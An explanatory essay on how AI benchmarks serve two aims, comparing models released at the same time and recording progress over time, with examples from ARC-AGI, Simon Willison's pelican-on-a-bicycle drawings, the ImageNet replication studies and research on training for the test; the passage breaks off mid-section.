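# Benchmarks for comparing AI models and benchmarks for recording progress over time

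## What a benchmark is and the two aims it can serve

An AI benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring rule, stated test conditions and published results. Benchmarks test models, the trained programs behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. Companies bring out models in named versions, called releases. In one week of September 2026, Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all made major releases. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, pointed out that the published scores made Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 look like the best of them at coding, ahead of GPT-6 and far ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5.1. Marie objected that such scores often come with so little information about the test set-up that they may not be comparable at all.

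Some people use benchmark scores to find out which model is best today, and others use them to find out how far models have come since last year. Writers on benchmarks tend to mention both aims together. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) counts comparing models and tracking progress among the standard uses. *Measuring what matters* (Bean, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and concluded that very few are rigorous, which makes both aims difficult to achieve. But a benchmark can be good for one aim and poor for the other, so it helps to consider them separately.

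### The parts of a benchmark

*The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes a basic recipe in which one splits the data in two, lets people use the training part however they like, and has them compete for the best ranking on the test part. This recipe covers tasks, scoring and a public ranking, but not the test conditions, which are everything besides the model that affects a result: the prompt, the tools, the time and number of attempts, and the reasoning effort, a setting for how much a model works through a problem before it answers. The funder Open Philanthropy uses "evaluation" for the complete process, including conditions and grading, to distinguish it from the benchmark itself.

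ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the nonprofit ARC Prize, has all four parts. Its tasks are unfamiliar puzzle games with several levels, and a model has to work out the rules by playing. The scoring rule turns the play into a percentage. The results go into a public table with dates. The most disputed condition is the harness, the software that gives a model its tasks and tools and collects its answers. ARC Prize reported two scores for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model got 62.7% with the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep, and 99.9% with a harness that preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

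When a task has no exact answer for software to match, a person or another model has to grade the output. *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, gives the example of the Remote Labor Index, which takes real projects from freelancing platforms and has people grade the AI's work against a human's. A judge may also be needed when there is a right answer but a model can word it in many ways. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the methodology page of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, lists a language model that checks whether two answers are equal.

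A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so near the top that it no longer separates them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for saturation. The top five models must be statistically indistinguishable, meaning that the gap between first and fifth place is within 1.96 standard errors, and the scores must be approaching the benchmark's ceiling. When the leaders bunch together well below the ceiling, the paper calls this stagnation, and later models' scores may still diverge. The paper found saturation in nearly half of 60 language benchmarks. ARC-AGI-1, the oldest test in ARC Prize's series, looks like a clear case because five releases between 13 October and 17 November 2026 all scored 98.5%.

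Contamination is the presence of test tasks or their answers in a model's training data. For example, a student might post a benchmark's questions and answers on a forum that a company later collects along with the rest of the web. The company's next model may then answer correctly from memory. Some benchmark makers put a unique string of characters in their files so that companies can filter them out, but, as Reuel and colleagues note, nobody can force a company to do so. Contamination can also affect measured levels more than rankings. When Zhu (2026) dropped the benchmarks flagged for contamination in *The Price of Intelligence*, the ranking of models hardly changed, but a price index based on the same scores shifted by 0.49 log points a year.

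### The two aims

A result can be written as R(m, v, c, t), the score of model m on version v of a test, under conditions c, on date t. The date is included because some things change over time without anyone recording them, such as the web pages a model can search during the test or the version of the model that acts as judge.

A same-date comparison is the aim of finding which of several models does better on one version of a test under the same conditions. Only the model varies:

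R(A, v, c, t) against R(B, v, c, t)

If B's score is higher by more than chance would produce, the model is the only thing left to explain it. (The proviso about chance is a real one. Of the 24 benchmarks that Reuel and colleagues assessed, 14 came with neither repeated runs nor any statement of statistical uncertainty.)

A progress record is the aim of showing how models released at different dates differ, in results that stay public over time. Now the date varies along with the model, and over months or years the version and the conditions tend to change too. The difference between an old result and a new one then has several parts:

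R(B, v₂, c₂, t₂) − R(A, v₁, c₁, t₁) = effect of the model + effect of the version + effect of the conditions + whatever else the date brought

A progress record is meant to isolate the effect of the model, so whoever keeps it must hold v and c fixed or account for changes in them.

ARC-AGI-3 shows how much the harness can affect measured progress. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the official harness, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% is 92.1 points higher, a rise that took only months. But 37.2 of those points are the difference between Astra's own two scores, and so come from the harness. The other 54.9 come from the model, assuming that ARC Prize's standard set-up was otherwise the same both times. This division is a bit arbitrary, because the harness's effect depends on the model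 used to measure it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) covers the effect of similar settings on Sol, and tripling 7.8% adds only about 16 points. Measured on Sol, the harness would account for about 16 points of the rise instead of 37.2.

Several methods can keep v and c from interfering. An evaluator who still has access to the old models can rerun them all alongside the new ones on the same day. Version and conditions are then the same for every model, and the release dates show how results changed over time. When that is impossible, statistics can help. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) notes that most benchmarks saturate within years or even months, and links many of them on one scale through the models that took more than one test. Epoch AI uses this method for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks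 to compare models over a longer period than any single test lasts.

Which aim a benchmark serves depends on how its results are used, so the same dataset can serve both. Koyejo makes a similar point in *Compass and certificate* about guiding research and certifying that a system is ready, which are "claims about which decision the score is allowed to support". The ARC-AGI-2 column in ARC Prize's *Results*, which covers the middle test in the series, can be used either way. Someone choosing a model in mid-November 2026 could read down the scores and find GPT-6.2 at 95.8%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 94.2%, Claude Fable 5.2 at 93.8% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen at 92.5%. Someone following Google's progress could read the same column by date and find Gemini 4 Argon at 91.3% on 13 October and Carbon at 94.2% on 10 November. Only the person following Google needs October's rows. That person also needs to know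 that ARC Prize changed neither the test nor the conditions between those dates, and whether Carbon is a successor to Argon or just a different size of model.

### Two borderline cases

Many leaderboards never delete results, but that alone does not make them records of progress. SvelteBench, a developer's test of how well models write code for the web framework Svelte, had 286 models on its board in December 2026. The board sorts by score and gives no release dates, so GPT-6.2 Astra (98.9%) sits below the older GPT-5.4 (100%) with nothing to show which came first. A reader could look up the dates, but not whether the developer ran all 286 models under the same conditions. Since 39 models tie at 100%, the recent end of any record made from this board would be flat.

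ARC Prize prints dates, but its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* includes results from both harnesses, and the wider ARC leaderboards also include competition entries that ran under strict compute limits. It seems best to treat a leaderboard with old entries as an archive of results. Its current results can be used to compare models at the same date if the test conditions match. The whole leaderboard can show progress over time only to the extent that its maintainer has recorded the date, version and conditions for each result.

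The other case is harder because its name includes the word "progress". *Progress over Points* (Jin, Hendryx and Nath, 2025) proposed benchmarks on which a better score is itself a scientific advance. The paper's own benchmark is built on the NanoGPT speedrun, a community contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contestants use one machine with eight H100 chips and must reach a loss of 3.28 on held-out text. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. Between June 2024 and the summer of 2025, the record fell from 45 minutes to just under three.

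In the version by Jin and colleagues, a language model receives an existing training program and proposes changes. The harness runs the altered program and returns its training time and loss, and good programs become the starting points for later rounds. To prevent cheating, the harness overrides the program's settings for the data and the loss function. Over 90 rounds and about 900 programs, OpenAI's o3 cut the training time from 175.2 seconds to 172.68, mainly by storing some large matrices at lower numerical precision. In later runs of 50 rounds each, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 173.28 seconds, GPT-5 Thinking 174.48 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 174.78.

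The run with three models is a same-date comparison, but a shaky one by the experimenters' own account, because Claude had the best time but often wrote programs that failed, and GPT-5 was still improving, so a longer run might have changed the order. o3 does not belong in this ranking because it had 90 rounds. The falling speedrun record does show change over time, with hardware and target held constant, but its entries are training programs, mostly written by people, so it tracks the progress of training methods and is little help in comparing AI models. Jin and colleagues care most about getting a faster program, which is a separate purpose from the two aims, since a faster program is useful whichever model wrote it and whether or not anyone compares models.

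The same speedrun can also be used as an ordinary test. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) turns the speedrun's history into 19 tasks. In each, an AI agent gets the training script of the previous record, with or without a hint about what the next record-holder changed, and has to reproduce the improvement. Because people have already found these improvements, the score measures the agent's performance. The tasks can be used to compare rival models now, or to test every new release for as long as the tasks stay hard enough.

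### Who needs which answer

Evaluators usually have more than these two purposes in mind, often at the same time. Epoch AI's list of nine questions is an example. Two of the questions require records of progress. One is whether AI is improving in fields where it should eventually have a large economic impact. The other is whether AI can do AI research, for which Epoch AI would like a suite of tests as an early indicator of runaway growth in capabilities. A third question, whether the gap between leading and trailing models is the same in every field, requires comparing models at the same date in each field.

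Several of the other questions vary something else in R(m, v, c, t). An evaluator can keep the model fixed and change the conditions to learn what it gains from thinking longer, or change the tasks to learn how well training carries over to unfamiliar problems. Epoch AI tests whether AI can improve with practice by having models play one long board game repeatedly, and so far they have improved little if at all. The question of why benchmark scores all correlate is partly about the tests themselves. The remaining two questions are whether AI can do a person's whole job and whether it can have new ideas, and answering them is largely a matter of watching for convincing cases. For whole jobs, Epoch AI suspects that repeated case studies, such as a real café that an AI agent owns and operates, may partly replace benchmarks.

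A buyer has the simplest need. A company that wants a model for customer service is choosing among models on sale now, so it needs only a same-date comparison on tasks like its own. It doesn't need to know how the models of 2024 performed. If it distrusts the published scores, it can run a pilot, an option that Koyejo points out a regulator does not have in the same way.

A forecaster needs a long record of progress and hardly needs to know which company leads this week. A test that saturated after eight months provides very little data for extrapolating a trend.

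Policymakers may need both to compare models and to record progress over time. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that AI companies adopt common limits, defined partly by pretraining loss (how well a model predicts text before its later training), and hold back at each limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a set milestone. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) responds by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve and weighing the idea. Limits of this kind also require a given value to mean the same thing next year as it does now, and the same thing at each company. Pretraining loss does not reflect the later stage of training in which models learn to write code and solve science problems, so a limit on loss alone could miss gains from that stage.

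The public mostly wants to know how AI has changed and whether the change is large. A record of progress can answer that, but few people will read a list of index values. A row of drawings of a pelican on a bicycle, one from each new model, is much easier to understand.

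## Drawings and videos kept as public records of progress

Since October 2024, Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about language models, has given new models the same request: "Generate an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle". An SVG file is code that lists shapes, positions and colours for a web browser to draw. Willison (2026) has filed 155 posts under a tag for the pelican. Two other series, of an otter using wifi on a plane and the actor Will Smith eating spaghetti, have a similar following.

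### How the pelican test works

In his June 2025 keynote, *2025 in LLMs so far, illustrated by Pelicans on Bicycles*, Willison gave several reasons for asking models to draw a pelican riding a bicycle as an SVG. The models he tests produce text, so they shouldn't be able to draw, but they can write code, and SVG is code. Bicycles are hard to draw, and most people can't remember how the triangles of the frame fit together. Pelicans are also hard to draw and are the wrong shape to ride a bicycle, so the model has to invent a way for the feet to reach the pedals. Models also tend to leave comments in the code, such as a note that the wheels come next, so a reader can follow the drawing step by step.

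In *Kimi K3, and what we can still learn from the pelican benchmark*, Willison (2026) wrote that he usually sends the prompt through the company's official interface for developers, using his own command-line program. If the company has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and the file is small enough, he may run the model on his laptop. He also often uses OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. He then posts the picture with a transcript, and often with the cost and the number of tokens (the small chunks of text by which companies bill).

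The routine has no scoring rule, so strictly speaking it is not a benchmark. Willison looks at each picture and writes down what he notices, such as whether the frame has the right shape, whether the legs are on either side of it, and whether the beak has a pouch.

Willison once ranked AI models' drawings of pelicans on bicycles, for his keynote at the AI Engineer World's Fair in San Francisco (*The last six months in LLMs, illustrated by pelicans on bicycles*, 2025). He had planned to review a whole year, but so much had happened that he covered only six months, which still included 30 significant releases and gave him 30 drawings to rank. With Claude's help, he built a web page that showed two drawings side by side, and took screenshots of 500 pairings. GPT-4.1 mini, a cheap OpenAI model, picked a winner in each screenshot and gave a reason. Willison converted the results into Elo ratings,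 the system used to rank chess players. The judging cost 18 cents. Drawings from Google's Gemini Pro models did well. Willison thought the judgements were pretty good, but said he should probably repeat the contest with a better judge.

Thirty pictures make 435 possible pairs, and each picture took part in about 33 of the 500 contests. That is a fair number for ranking the pictures, but the ranking of the models was less certain because there was only about one picture per release, and a second attempt by the same model might have been better or worse. AI Engineer's *What Pelicans on Bicycles Reveal About LLM Progress*, the organiser's summary of the talk, adds that the result depends on the judge and the choice of pairings.

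### From a joke to advice against comparing models

The test started as a joke about how absurdly hard it is to compare models. Willison was then surprised to find that, for about a year, better models drew better pelicans, though the match was never perfect. In the 2025 keynote he showed a poor pelican from OpenAI's o1-pro that cost 88 cents and a much better one from Gemini 2.5 Pro that cost about 4.5 cents.

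By November 2025, the quality of a model's pelican matched the quality of the model less closely. Willison (2026) wrote in *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes* that the "best" model changed five times that month. He thought Gemini 3 drew the best pelican of the group, but most people who worked with the models preferred Claude Opus 4.5 for the next couple of months. The mismatch was much bigger in April 2026, when Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a 20.9 GB Chinese model that he ran on his laptop, drew a better pelican than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which got the bicycle frame wrong. Willison concluded in May that the pelican had "firmly exceeded its limits as a useful benchmark".

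In July he wrote that the connection with model quality was "mostly severed". GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, had drawn better pelicans than GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, and although he liked GLM, he did not believe it was as capable as Fable. "So don't go using pelicans to compare models!" he wrote. He said the test's biggest limitation is that a single drawing does not show whether a model can use tools reliably as a conversation grows long, the ability that matters most in current models.

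In September, Willison called the pelican "probably the world's stupidest benchmark" in a keynote published as *2026 in LLMs (so far)*, but he still used it there to show how badly the leading models of November 2025 drew bicycles. So he no longer relies on the pelican to compare different companies' models at the same date, but still finds it useful for showing change over time.

### Did the companies train for it?

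Readers have repeatedly asked Willison how he knows that AI companies don't train their models on his test. His main answer, in *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?* (Willison, 2025), was that they would get caught. If a model drew an excellent pelican on a bicycle, he would try it on many other creatures and vehicles, and a model trained only on the pelican would do notably worse on those. He added that if anyone was training for the test, it was going badly, because even the best models' pelicans were still "laughably awful". He joked that his long-term plan was to trick several companies into spending vast resources on cheating until he got one great pelican. Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI had also denied that the company optimises for SVG art.

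In February 2026, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which drew a really good pelican with a fish in the bicycle's basket. Google's Jeff Dean posted a video of an animated pelican on a bicycle, along with a frog on a penny-farthing, a giraffe driving a tiny car, an ostrich on roller skates, a turtle doing a skateboard trick and a dachshund driving a stretch limousine. Willison remarked that perhaps the labs had been paying attention after all.

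Google's animals suggest a problem with Willison's plan to catch cheats, because a company that practises on many animals and vehicles would still pass when he swaps the pelican for an ostrich and the bicycle for roller skates. Willison more or less conceded this in July 2026. He was still unconvinced that companies were training on the pelican itself, since he would then expect much better results, but he thought Gemini might have been optimised for any animal on any vehicle. In October, Willison (2026) wrote that Google was the only company where he knew staff had worked specifically on SVG.

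He has since used a stranger prompt with no vehicle in it as a check: an armadillo in fishnet tights jaywalking on Mars. He ran it on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 because that model's reasoning on the pelican prompt began, "This is the classic pelican-on-bicycle SVG test". Recognising the test is weak evidence of training for it, because the pelican is famous and a model could have learned about it from ordinary web pages. *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?* (Castillo, 2026) checked more systematically, using 1,008 drawings from seven models.

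Willison picked the pelican partly because it seemed too ridiculous for any company to train on, but companies now also have a commercial reason to make their models better at drawing with code. Willison (2026) writes in *Code-driven AI illustrations are more useful than images from dedicated image models* that models released in the second half of 2026 tend to be much better at visual design than their predecessors. People use them to write posters, diagrams and game graphics as code, because they can then edit each element separately.

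### What Willison still uses it for

Some of the test's remaining uses are practical. Willison has to run a model to get a pelican from it, so the test makes him try the model. The drawing confirms that the model can write valid SVG and has some grasp of geometry, which matters more for the small models that run on his laptop. He can also share the drawing, and readers of the discussion site Hacker News ask where it is when he is late.

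The test also gives a rough idea of cost. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, used 16,658 output tokens on its pelican, 13,241 of them for reasoning, and the picture cost 25 cents. Willison noticed that the short prompt counted as 95 input tokens, where OpenAI's software counts 10, and that the single word "hi" counted as 86. He suspected that Moonshot was adding about 85 tokens of hidden instructions to every request.

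He gets more out of comparing releases in one family, and one model at several levels of reasoning effort. Willison (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.1 made me a really nice animated pelican*, ran the prompt at all five of that model's levels:

| Reasoning effort | Output tokens | Time | Cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Low | 1,998 | 23.8 seconds | 10.0 cents |
| Medium | 1,977 | 23 seconds | 9.9 cents |
| High | 2,612 | 29.6 seconds | 13.1 cents |
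| Extra high | 36,767 | 7 min 51 s | $1.83 |
| Max | 65,927 | 13 min 54 s | $3.30 |

The model seems to have skipped reasoning at the two lowest effort levels, and its picture at high effort looked much like the ones it drew at those levels. At max effort it drew the best pelican Willison had seen from any Anthropic model, with a leg on each side of the bicycle frame, feet on the pedals and a wing on the handlebars. That picture cost 33 times as much as the one at low effort.

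Three days later, in *The Pelican comparison grid for Astra is pretty interesting*, Willison (2026) made a grid of pelicans drawn by GPT-6 Astra and the three models of OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 family at each effort level. He judged that Astra's pelican at low effort, which cost 9.55 cents, was better than GPT-5.6 Sol's at any level. A grid like this helps to separate the effect of the model from that of the effort setting. More effort didn't always help, since he preferred Sol's picture at extra high to the one at max.

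Later entries show mixed progress. Willison found the late-September pelicans from GPT-6.1 Sol "not notably different" from those of the GPT-6 family. In October he saw material improvements between Meta's monthly releases. In November, Meta's small Muse Ember drew pelicans about as good as those from Muse Wonder, which costs 40 times as much, and the quality of Muse Ember's drawings did not clearly vary with the effort setting. Willison (2026) wrote that Gemini pelicans had "all been great for a while now", so he also asked Gemini 4 Carbon for an animation of a giant robot stomping around New York.

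*GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* (Willison, 2026) includes a grid, dated 17 November, of twelve pictures from four OpenAI models at three levels of effort. All twelve show a recognisable pelican and bicycle. They differ most clearly in the detail of the feathers and in how convincingly the bird steers and pedals.

### What else changed in the pelican series

The prompt has stayed the same since 2024, but the conditions have changed. In October 2025, for example, Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 model, which had no effort settings, drew a bad pelican with 1,513 output tokens. A year later Willison put it next to a far better one by Haiku 5.5 at max effort, which had used 67,647 tokens, nearly 45 times as many. Haiku 5.5's low-effort picture is a closer comparison, because it used roughly 1,900 tokens, judging by its cost. It was the only one of the model's five pelicans without a good bicycle frame.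 Some of the year's visible progress therefore came from letting the model work for longer.

Comparing releases at the same effort setting does not fully solve this, because a setting can mean different amounts of work in different releases. Dividing the costs in the November grid by OpenAI's prices gives about 12,600 output tokens at max for GPT-6 Astra and about 22,200 for GPT-6.2 Astra. At extra high, the count falls from about 6,800 to 4,400.

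Sometimes a model produces no picture to compare. At max effort, Claude Fable 5.2 used 128,000 tokens on thinking and ran out before it had drawn anything, as Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 had done before it. Willison instead posted the best of Fable 5.2's other pelicans, which was drawn at extra high effort. For Fable 5.1 he had featured the max-effort picture, so the two pelicans differ in effort as well as in model. Early entries often had one picture per model. Now there may be five or six, and Willison chooses which one to include in the post and links to the others.

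He has corrected for changed conditions at least once. Kimi K3 had only one effort level when he tested it in July. When Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in October with three, he ran K3 again at the same three levels so that he could compare the two models at each level.

After a Hacker News reader called the pelican a solved benchmark and asked for an animated one, Willison had Fable 5.1 animate its best drawing for $1.37. He has also asked Sonnet 5.5 for a three-dimensional version. These are new tasks with the same subject, so their results aren't part of the original series of drawings.

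### The otter and the spaghetti

Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, has results going back to 2021 for the prompt "otter on a plane using wifi". In June 2025 he used 32 otters to show the recent history of AI, including pictures from image generators, drawings that text models had written as code, and video. In November 2025 he said the otter test might be saturated, and then moved it to video.

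The video prompts still include the otter, the plane and the wifi, but the models now have more to do. A still picture has to be convincing at only one moment, while in a video the otter has to keep its shape as it moves. Newer video models also produce sound. An early otter and a recent one may therefore come from the same prompt but be attempts at different tasks. The kind of model also varies, since an image generator produces a picture directly, while a text model has to describe it in code.

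No one person maintains the series of AI videos of Will Smith eating spaghetti. In March 2023 a Reddit user posted the first one, made with an early video model called ModelScope. Smith's face kept changing shape, and the clip became a standard joke about AI video. People have since tried the scene on new video models and posted the results next to the original. One famous entry, a parody Smith posted in February 2024, was presented as an improved AI video but is real footage of him eating spaghetti.

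The maker of the original clip joined several short segments together, and the model produced no sound. By May 2025 Google's Veo 3 could generate sound with the video, and viewers noticed that the spaghetti crunched. The newer clip looked better, but its sound could be wrong, which was not possible in the silent original. Copyright blocks have also affected the series, because some services refuse requests for a real actor or a protected character. Anyone who wants to continue it has to reword the prompt or use another company's model, so a gap in the series may reflect a company's policy rather than its model's ability.

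### The three series compared

| | Pelican | Otter | Spaghetti |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Same sentence since October 2024; animation and 3D are extras | Same phrase, but for pictures, code and then video | Same scene; wording depends on who posts |
| Attempts | Usually one at each effort level | Can differ with the tool | Usually unknown |
| Selection | Willison features one picture and links to the rest | Mollick chooses | Whoever posts chooses, and viewers decide what spreads |
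| Judge | Willison; GPT-4.1 mini for one ranking | Mollick and his readers | The audience |
| Archive | Dated posts under one tag, often with transcripts and costs | Mollick's posts and newsletter | Clips scattered over social media |

The number of attempts matters because a model's output varies between tries. A person who generates twenty spaghetti clips and posts the best one can make a model look much better than someone who posts the first. Willison's habit of running the prompt once at each level avoids most of this selection effect, although a single try can be unlucky.

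Willison claims the most for his series. He used to think a good pelican was a fair sign of a good model, but he now claims only that the pictures are worth comparing between releases in one family or between levels of effort. Mollick uses the otters to show how quickly AI-generated images and video have improved. People who share the spaghetti clips mostly want to show how far AI video has come since 2023, which is easy because almost any video looks good beside the original clip.

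Willison's transcripts give the pelican test a further advantage, because anyone can send the same prompt to the same model while the company still offers it. Repeating a video test also depends on old models staying available, and some are already gone. Willison mentions that OpenAI has shut down Sora, its video generator, so nobody can use it to make another spaghetti video.

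## Why a result can serve one aim and fail the other

Once a company withdraws a model, nobody can run it again, so newer models can only be compared with its old score. That comparison is fair only if the test measured the old model the same way it measures the new ones. Comparing two models on the same date requires less, because the test can be wrong as long as its error is the same for both.

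### An error that cancels on one date

Suppose that a model's score is its true merit plus an error that affects every model tested that year equally:

score = merit + e(year)

A model's score is its merit plus an error. Merit is the score the model would get on a perfect test, and the error combines the effects of the version, the conditions and the date. Two scores from the same year contain the same error, so subtracting one from the other removes it. Subtracting a year-one score from a year-two score leaves e(2) − e(1), the change in error between the two years, in the result.

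For example, an evaluator tests models A and B in year one, and models C and D in year two with a judge that is 4 points stricter:

| Year | Model | True merit | Error | Score |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One | A | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| One | B | 63 | 0 | 63 |
| Two | C | 66 | −4 | 62 |
| Two | D | 69 | −4 | 65 |

A buyer in year two correctly sees that D is 3 points better than C. But someone following progress sees the score fall from 63 for B to 62 for C, when there was really a gain of 3 points. From A to D, the record shows 5 points of progress, but the real gain was 9.

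An evaluator can't detect the mistake from the scores alone, because an unchanged judge would also have produced 60, 63, 62 and 65 if C had been slightly worse than B. To correct it, the evaluator has to know that the judge changed, as judges and harnesses often do. If the new judge regraded B's old answers, B would get 59 and C's 3-point gain would reappear.

The judge for a progress record can be inaccurate as long as it is consistent. If the judge had been 4 points too strict in both years, the scores would have been 56, 59, 62 and 65, and each 3-point step would have been correct.

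The argument holds only if the error is equal for all models, which isn't true near the ends of a scale. If scores can't go below zero, the stricter judge would give 0 and 1 to two models that should get 2 and 5, so the gap between them would be wrong even when both are scored on the same date.

### ImageNet's second test set

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that researchers used through the 2010s to compare object-recognition programs. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a second test set of 10,000 photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could. They took photographs uploaded to Flickr in a similar period to the originals and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to select the ones that showed the right object. They then tested more than 60 models,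 from about a decade of research, on both sets.

Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, but the order of the models hardly changed. Five of them show the pattern:

| Model | Original test | New test | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

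Models scored lower on the new photographs than on the old ones. If someone had kept VGG-19's old score of 74.2% and tested the later NASNet only on the new photographs, they would have recorded a loss of 2 points, although NASNet beats VGG-19 by 8.3 points on the old test and by 10.3 on the new one.

One possible explanation was that researchers had spent years tuning their models to the particular pictures in the old test. If so, later models should have lost the most, because they followed the most tuning. Recht and colleagues found the opposite. The new accuracy was roughly 1.11 times the old accuracy minus 20.2 points, so a model at 80% lost 11.4 points and a model at 60% lost 13.6. This difference was too small to reorder models that were far apart. The experiment could not rule out that tuning had inflated every model's score by about the same amount, which would cancel out when comparing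 models but still make all of them look better than they were.

Recht and colleagues suspected that the new pictures were slightly harder, and showed how easily this can happen. They made three test sets from the same pool of correctly labelled Flickr pictures, varying only the share of workers who had to have selected a picture for it to be included. Models scored about 2 points higher than on the original test when the set contained the pictures workers selected most often, and about 12 points lower on the set meant to match the original. This 14-point difference is about as large as the whole range of scores among the networks that came after AlexNet.

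Even the matching was flawed. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, pointed out that with only about ten workers per picture, luck affects how many select it. The Flickr pool contained more doubtful pictures than ImageNet, whose makers had already removed many of them, so a Flickr picture with a high count was more likely to have been lucky than an ImageNet picture with the same count. When they showed each picture to 40 workers, the workers selected the original pictures 85.2% of the time and the new ones 80.7% of the time. Correcting for this bias left only about 3.6 points of the average 11.7-point drop unexplained.

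So most of the drop came from how a careful team built the new test. If a progress record replaced an old test with a new one in the same way, it would show a decline in progress that had not occurred.

The order of image models has stayed the same under much bigger changes than this one. The essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems describes ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images designed to be as unlike ImageNet as possible in everything except size. When researchers trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. The essay concludes that rankings, rather than scores, are the main scientific product of benchmarks. Koyejo is more cautious and calls the result of Recht and colleagues "a proof of possibility, not a theorem about benchmarks".

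The ImageNet models had mostly learned from the same training pictures, but companies choose their own training data for language models. This difference matters because some data prepares a model for a test much better than other data does.

### When some models have practised for the test

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) studied what happens when developers use their knowledge of a test during training, for instance by adding many multiple-choice questions to the data. This differs from contamination because the model doesn't have to see any question from the test itself. The researchers consider the practice acceptable, or at least unavoidable.

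They tested 56 base models, meaning models that have not yet had the later training that makes them useful assistants. They divided them into those trained before and after November 2023, because developers' reports began to mention such practices around then. The tests were MMLU, which asks multiple-choice questions about many academic subjects, and GSM8K, which consists of mathematical word problems. A model trained with more computing power usually does better, so they separated that effect from the effect of being new:

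accuracy = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r + noise

C is the computing power used in training, c is the point at which models begin to do better than guessing, and r is the accuracy of guessing. N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal computing power, which was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

The researchers then gave every model the same extra training: about 100,000 multiple-choice examples from other benchmarks for MMLU, and about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. The older models, some of which had scored no better than guessing, improved a lot, while the newer ones improved little. The newer models' lead shrank and was no longer statistically significant.

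This much extra training might hide real differences between models, so Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues checked their method using only the older models. They gave copies of these models the extra training, and the copies gained a lead over the originals similar to the newer models' lead. Further training for both groups removed the lead, as it should have, because the copies' only advantage was practice.

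They also checked whether the newer models had memorised answers. On two other benchmarks, ARC Challenge (which is unrelated to ARC-AGI) and HellaSwag, the usual method is to see which answer the model rates as the most likely continuation of the question. The newer models had no significant lead when tested this way. They had a large lead when the researchers instead listed the answers, as in MMLU, and asked the model to choose one. The questions were the same, so the newer models were probably just better at multiple choice.

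This kind of error doesn't cancel out when models are compared on a single date, because some have had more training for the test than others. After the models were given equal training, they moved by an average of 7.7 places in the GSM8K ranking, and one moved by 21. The error also affects records of progress, because training for the test became more common over time. The researchers measured how much the best accuracy at each level of computing power had risen since November 2023. With equal training, the improvement was one-sixth as large.

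The analysis compares models at equal computing power, so it doesn't show that AI stopped improving in 2023. Developers were also using more computing power and making smaller models that did as well as larger ones. Llama 3 8B, for example, closely matched Llama 2 70B, which took similar computing power to train but costs much more to run. For a buyer whose own work resembles the test, a model that has practised for it really is the better choice, so the raw scores mislead that buyer less than someone who plans to train the model further anyway.

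It can be hard to give every model equal practice. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, trained one model on several sets of mathematics examples and found that its accuracy on the MATH500 test varied by more than 16 points. Their alternative is to have each model practise first on one question with a known answer, then on the test questions without their answers. In the second stage, the model gets a reward whenever its answer to a question matches the one it gives most often. To check that this didn't merely fit the model to those questions, they let models practise on half of a test and found that the models did almost as well on the other half.

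They applied the method to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model, and to versions that other researchers had trained further to improve reasoning. In published results, these versions beat the original by 27 points on average. After equal practice, the gap almost disappeared. One exception was DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had been trained on a stronger model's outputs and kept its lead, so the method doesn't make all models look equal. Both methods require changing the model's weights, which outsiders often can't do with the leading commercial models.

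### Good for following one family, poor for comparing rivals

Unequal practice can also make a benchmark better for recording progress than for comparing rivals. Suppose that one company always trains its models on multiple-choice questions and another never does. Each family of models then has its own fixed error:

score = merit + e(year) + f(family)

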